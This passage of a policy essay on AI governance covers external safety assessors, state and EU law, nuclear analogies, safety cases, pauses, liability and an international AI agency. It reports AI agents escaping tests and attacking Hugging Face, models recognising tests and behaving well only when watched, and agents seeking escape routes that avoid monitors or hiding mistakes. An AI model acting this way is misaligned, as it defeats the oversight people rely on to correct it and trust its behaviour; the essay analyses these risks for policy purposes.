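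These terms are better than those of the summer trial, because readers can at least learn that something is missing. But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who say the terms fall far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

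OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to give assessors a larger role over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. AI companies also worry that evaluators might pass secrets to rivals. That justifies some confidentiality, but a list of approved employees makes it harder for a worried engineer to approach an assessor privately. Aviation avoids this problem by having pilots report safety concerns to NASA.

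Zvi thinks people should welcome the programme and still hold OpenAI to the stronger promise. The four organisations can criticise a decision, but under the published terms they cannot block a release or a training run.

### What governments can require

OpenAI says the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to press reports at the time, the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It could help if the companies follow it and outsiders can see when one does not, but a company would still gain an advantage by quietly doing less.

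Some US states have passed binding laws. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has a law on audits. GovAI notes that the California and New York laws and the EU's AI Act build on the companies' own frameworks. A law that requires a company to follow its own framework is only as strict as that framework, and the company can rewrite the framework, as Anthropic did in February.

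Bonta's lawsuit relies on state laws against public nuisance and unfair competition and asks the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged wrongdoing, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If he wins, other developers will have a financial reason to take more care during testing. The court could also make OpenAI produce internal records that would help show whether staff missed the warnings or ignored them. OpenAI disputes the allegations, which are so far unproven.

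The European Union has the strongest powers. Under its AI Act, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, examine a model and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

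OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to meet the EU's code of practice and California's law. Its definition of systemic risk includes severe harm from developing or storing a model, as well as from releasing it. Including development matters because the models that attacked Hugging Face were undergoing an internal test at the time. An order to withdraw a model from the market doesn't affect one that is still in the laboratory, so a regulator would have to learn about the danger and act before release.

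## Which lessons carry over to AI, and which do not?

Many of the remedies that governments and companies propose for AI come from older industries. OpenAI hopes to write safety cases, and some national leaders want an agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. How well these remedies worked depended partly on the industry, and AI differs from those older industries in important ways.

### The conditions behind each remedy

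A pause is easier to maintain when few people can do the work. Inspectors can track bomb material because it is scarce and hard to make. Engineers could estimate the chance of a meltdown because they knew what they were trying to prevent and could measure how often pumps and generators failed. A safety case stays valid only while the system it describes stays much the same. American utilities inspect one another's plants because an accident at one would hurt them all.

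| Condition | Remedies that need it most | Nuclear energy | Synthetic biology | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Pauses, international inspection | Yes, about 30 countries run reactors | In 1974, but not now | A few companies lead, with others close behind |
| Scarce materials | International inspection | Yes, enriched uranium and plutonium | Mostly no | Advanced chips are scarce, but finished models are easy to copy |
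| A defined physical hazard | Calculated probabilities, safety cases | Yes, fuel that must stay cool | Only for known pathogens | No |
| Frequent small failures | Incident reporting, calculated probabilities | Yes | Yes, but records are poor | Yes, but outsiders hear of few |
| Slow change | Safety cases | Yes, reactors run for decades | Partly | No, new models appear every few months |
| Operators suffer from one another's accidents | Peer inspection | Yes, through insurance and public opinion | Sometimes, as when funding stops for everyone | Partly |

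AI also has two advantages over nuclear power. Developers can repeat a test thousands of times at little cost, and they can release a model to a few users first and withdraw it if something goes wrong. In June 2026, a US government directive told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. This shows that a company can withdraw a model quickly, but also that a precaution aimed at some users can deprive many others of a useful model.

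Staged release has limits, however. Nobody can recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make it work, have left the company's control. Staged release also does not prevent accidents before release, and the recent escapes that Biometric Update describes all happened during testing.

### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and the rules that govern it. Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. States controlled nuclear technology from the start, but private companies lead in AI. After Hiroshima, nobody could doubt what an atomic bomb would do, whereas experts still disagree about the dangers of AI.

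Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even if the two technologies differ. People can draw concepts such as deterrence from it, learn what is likely to fail, and come to take ambitious proposals seriously. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz discusses, conclude that rivals would also consider an AI agreement unfair if it locked in one country's advantage.

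The warning is sensible, but it rests on one case, and the start of the Cold War might have made any plan fail. Hatz's defence also makes the comparison hard to fault, because she counts differences between the technologies as lessons too. Asking whether a particular remedy would work for AI is more informative.

Some critics think the comparison makes AI look too dangerous. In a 2023 article for Vox, Divyansh Kaushik and Matt Korda argued that panic about overhyped risks could lead to the wrong kind of regulation. The research on dread in section 3 makes this plausible, since people who associate AI with nuclear weapons may come to fear harmless uses of AI as well.

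Other critics think the comparison makes AI companies look more careful than they are. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that early nuclear risk analyses helped establish limits on risk that society accepted. They say AI companies have borrowed the language of safety engineering but replaced its methods with vaguer ones and chosen their own limits. The summary of the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* was misleading, and an AI company that used the same terms with much weaker evidence could mislead people even more.

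These two criticisms are compatible, because people could exaggerate both the danger of AI and the strength of the safeguards. The survey answers in section 6 differ too widely to show whether the danger is exaggerated. But the company frameworks in section 10 use words such as "sufficient" without any agreed limit on risk, which supports Khlaaf and Myers West's criticism.

### Calculating the chance of an accident

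*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. Koessler and Schuett chose ten that AI companies could use, and left out those designed to check the reliability of hardware or of people doing routine tasks. They think the fault trees and event trees used in reactor risk estimates may be too simplistic on their own, because an AI catastrophe would involve technical, economic and political events that affect one another.

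One technique they recommend is bow tie analysis. A team writes the danger in the middle of a page, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, then marks the safeguard that should interrupt each path. If the danger is an AI agent escaping from a test, the causes might include a badly configured network, and the consequences might include an attack on another company. The team can then see which paths still need a safeguard.

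System-theoretic process analysis starts with an unwanted outcome and works backwards to find how each safeguard could fail to have its intended effect. This can reveal problems even when every part works. For example, before the July attack, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover some of the testing in which models could use tools, so even a perfectly reliable monitor would have missed the attack.

Koessler and Schuett also strongly recommend the Delphi method from section 7, and want companies to assess risks before training a model as well as before releasing it. They stress that none of these techniques is sufficient, and that companies must also test models for dangerous abilities. They base their recommendations on how the techniques work in other industries, and report no trial that tested whether the techniques prevent AI accidents.

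A reactor-style risk estimate can be much too low for an AI agent that looks for ways around its safeguards. Suppose that an agent tries to escape in one of every 10,000 test runs, its isolation fails in 1% of attempts, and monitoring misses 5% of the escapes. If these failures are independent, a company that does 10 million runs a year will have an undetected escape about once every two years. But a capable agent may look for an escape route that also avoids the monitor. If 1% of attempts defeat both safeguards in this way, the company will have about ten undetected escapes a year. Reactor safeguards can also fail together, for example in a tsunami, but not because the hazard adapts to them.

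AI companies can still measure parts of this calculation, such as how many simulated attacks their monitoring misses, and use the results to compare designs. The Lewis review reached a similar conclusion about reactors. A single figure for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe would be far less reliable, because nobody can list all the ways it might happen.

### Safety cases when the system may recognise a test

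A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer to show that a system is safe, and this requirement could carry over directly to AI. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues describe four arguments a developer might make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even if it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe.

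The argument that a model is unable to cause harm is the easiest of these to test, but it becomes harder to make as models improve. OpenAI can no longer argue that Astra is unable to carry out cyberattacks, so it has to rely on controls and on the model's good behaviour.

Cheap testing should help to establish how often an AI model misbehaves. If a model misbehaves in none of 3,000 independent tests, its true rate of misbehaviour is probably below 0.1%. This assumes that it behaves the same way outside tests, but a model, unlike a reactor, may recognise a test and behave differently. If it recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 300 are informative, and the limit rises to 1%. If it recognises them all, the results are no evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

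Some AI models can recognise tests. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. In pairs with one of each, the best model rated the one from a test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. In a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, training reduced the rate at which OpenAI's o3 secretly broke rules from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised tests more often, which may explain some of the improvement. Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may be better at telling tests from real use.

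The United Nations' scientific panel on AI warned in September 2026 that safeguards designed today may not work "once agents can understand them and plan around them", according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

Safety cases would therefore need to change for AI. Developers would have to show how often a model can tell a test from real use, and include evidence that does not depend on its behaviour, such as how well it is isolated. They would also have to update the case whenever the model or its tools changed. The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years, by which time an AI model would be obsolete. There is only modest evidence that safety cases work in other industries, and nobody has shown that they prevent AI accidents.

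### Inspecting rivals and reporting failures

Peer inspection would be hard to copy. Most American utilities served separate regions, so they lost little by showing one another how they worked, but AI companies compete for the same customers. Countries may face a similar problem. In research on nuclear cooperation that Hatz describes, Jeffrey Ding found that sharing complex safety technology required a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

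In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's publicly available models and published the results, which is the closest thing to peer inspection so far. The exercise showed that rivals can cooperate, but neither company inspected the other's training or security, where the failures of 2026 occurred.

AI companies share some of the damage from one another's accidents. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, political leaders called for stricter rules for every developer. But unlike nuclear utilities, AI companies have no shared insurance pool that would make Anthropic pay for an accident at OpenAI. Utilities that ignored a bad review also risked higher premiums and a regulator's attention. Independent evaluators already work inside OpenAI, and they are better suited to reviewing it than rival companies because they have less use for its secrets. But they would need similar backing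 from insurers or regulators.

Incident reporting would need fewer changes. AI systems fail often, and companies can record every action an agent takes, which gives investigators more evidence than a pilot's memory. Ortega, in a proposal that Hatz reviews, argues that developers should decide in advance which events they must report. Otherwise, a company could decide after an embarrassing failure that it didn't have to report it.

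Reports should also cover failures during testing and state how many tests a company ran, so that outsiders can calculate the failure rate. As in aviation, employees should be able to report to a body that cannot punish them, and a separate body needs the power to act on those reports. The main new problem is that an AI agent might learn to hide its mistakes, so reports could become rarer as the danger grew. No one has isolated the effect of reporting on aviation safety, but reporting takes few resources and could pass on warnings like the one that never reached Three Mile Island.

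### Pauses and liability

The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA worked because few laboratories could do the experiments and because tests could soon show whether the danger was real. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on global risks, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Thousands of people signed it, but no leading developer paused.

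A company can still benefit from a short pause on its own. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September 2026 was long enough to find and repair several flaws. A longer pause requires rivals to stop too, and a way for each to check that the others have. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, telling the Security Council that "the race is not a law of nature" and that companies choose to take part in it. They do have a choice, but the race in section 4 shows why a binding rule would be more useful than an appeal to conscience.

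The leading developers also matter less if others can catch up during the pause. AI developers could limit a pause to the most dangerous kinds of work, as biologists did after Asilomar. Such a pause would hold up less work and be easier to keep, provided that outsiders could tell which training runs it covered.

Liability does not require competitors to trust one another. Nuclear law makes the plant's operator liable. AI law would have to settle whether the developer or the user is liable, and what should happen when someone modifies a model that anyone can download. Insurers also have little data for pricing the risk of AI.

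The harder problem is that no company could pay for a global catastrophe. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse, courts add punitive damages for the larger danger. Suppose an accident did $10 million of damage but had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from the catastrophe was $1 billion, so the company would pay $1.01 billion in total.

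This would give companies a reason to prevent disasters they could never pay for. But nobody knows how to reliably estimate the chance of such a disaster, and if the court put it at one in a million, the extra damages would fall to $10 million. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and limit how far they may exceed the actual harm. Weil's proposal would therefore need new laws, and no country has tried it.

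### An international agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert material to weapons. Countries declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check these declarations with measurements, cameras and seals. In February 2026 Sam Altman said that the world may need "something like an IAEA" for AI, as Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports.

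On 21 September, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The institution could set standards, help to verify that developers follow them and bring countries together when AI systems reach certain levels of capability. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counted 22 leaders endorsing the call. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. The call is not binding and does not define the levels of capability.

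China and the United States, the two countries that lead in AI, disagree about international control. At the Security Council two days later, China's ambassador called for stronger regulation and cooperation across borders. The United States opposed a global regulator and wanted countries to share good practice instead, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres tried again in November, asking governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks with "independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

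The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, told RIA Novosti in July that he opposed global control of AI. The Saudi newspaper Al Watan reported that his reasons were the complexity of the algorithms and the number of developers. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because nobody could easily control the spread of the technology.

Supporters of inspection reply that an agency could track chips instead of software. Training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Mauricio Baker, whose study Hatz discusses, argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking compliance with nuclear arms agreements if governments concentrated on hardware and prepared the methods in advance. But chips do not give off radiation, so they are harder to detect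 than uranium. Others can also copy a trained model and run it on far fewer chips than its training needed.

The politics may be harder than the technology. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, countries without nuclear weapons must accept inspection of all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open. An AI agency that copied this arrangement might inspect every country except the United States and China, which produce the most capable models. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries getting nuclear weapons.

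The IAEA's record is mixed. It missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 could have them by the 1970s. Alliances and the expense of a weapons programme also discouraged countries from building the bomb, so it is unclear how much inspections contributed.

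An AI agency could start by sharing test results and incident reports, which would be easier than inspection and would not require power over any laboratory. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, notes that British and American institutes already test leading models under voluntary agreements, and asks why the other 191 countries should not have the same assurance. Sharing this information could prevent failures that happen because a warning did not reach the people who needed it, but it would not stop a company or government from hiding information.

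Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, thinks a treaty would take years while companies carried on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he calls for governments to enforce existing laws and threaten executives with prison. Governments could do this while negotiating a treaty.

### Resilience or restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would rather prepare society to withstand AI's failures than limit who can build it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. New abilities may appear quickly in a laboratory, but organisations take much longer to adopt them, especially where mistakes are dangerous. This gives people time to notice problems and respond.

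They also think restrictions are fragile. As training becomes cheaper and knowledge spreads, more people can build a given kind of model, and a single leak can make a secret model public. Restrictions would also leave the world dependent on a few companies, so a fault at one could affect everyone.

A model also doesn't always have enough information to predict how someone will use its answers. A request to write a persuasive email could come from a salesman or a fraudster. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want many defences placed where the harm would occur, such as filters that detect fraudulent email. They also recommend incident reporting, early warning systems and support for people who use AI to defend against attacks.

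People can build resilience to a disaster even if they disagree about how likely it is. *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty* (Gutfraind, 2023) collects more than 110 strategies that experts use in different fields, including several layers of defence and plans for recovering after a failure. Many of them work even when nobody can predict what will go wrong. Gutfraind did not measure how well they would work against risks from AI.

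The main objection is that resilience depends on people surviving the first failure. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that AI far more capable than humans would pursue its own goals rather than be a weapon that people control. If such a system took control, nobody would be able to learn from the mistake. Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning.

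Suppose ten serious AI failures will occur, each with an independent 1% chance of becoming irreversible. The chance that at least one becomes irreversible is about 10%. A restriction that halved the number of failures would lower that chance to about 5%, and so would a resilience measure that halved each failure's chance of becoming irreversible. Better recovery from the other failures would save lives but leave the overall chance at 10%. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether measures such as better computer security and emergency plans could stop a failure from growing, or only repair the damage afterwards.

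Narayanan and Kapoor expect many smaller failures to come before the dangerous ones. The events of 2026 partly support this view, since people survived the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI then improved its safeguards. But another model reached the internet two months later. The UN panel also warned that stopping the July attack does not guarantee that people can reliably control agents now, and more capable models may be better at hiding what they do.

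Restrictions and resilience can be combined. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2023) describes prevention, response and resilience as successive layers of defence against a catastrophe. For AI, restrictions make most sense for irreversible steps, such as publishing the weights of a model that could help people make a biological weapon. Resilience is better suited to fraud and other harms that happen often and leave time to respond. Resilience would also be useful if governments tried to ban superintelligence, because they would need years to negotiate the ban and could not be sure that everyone was obeying it.
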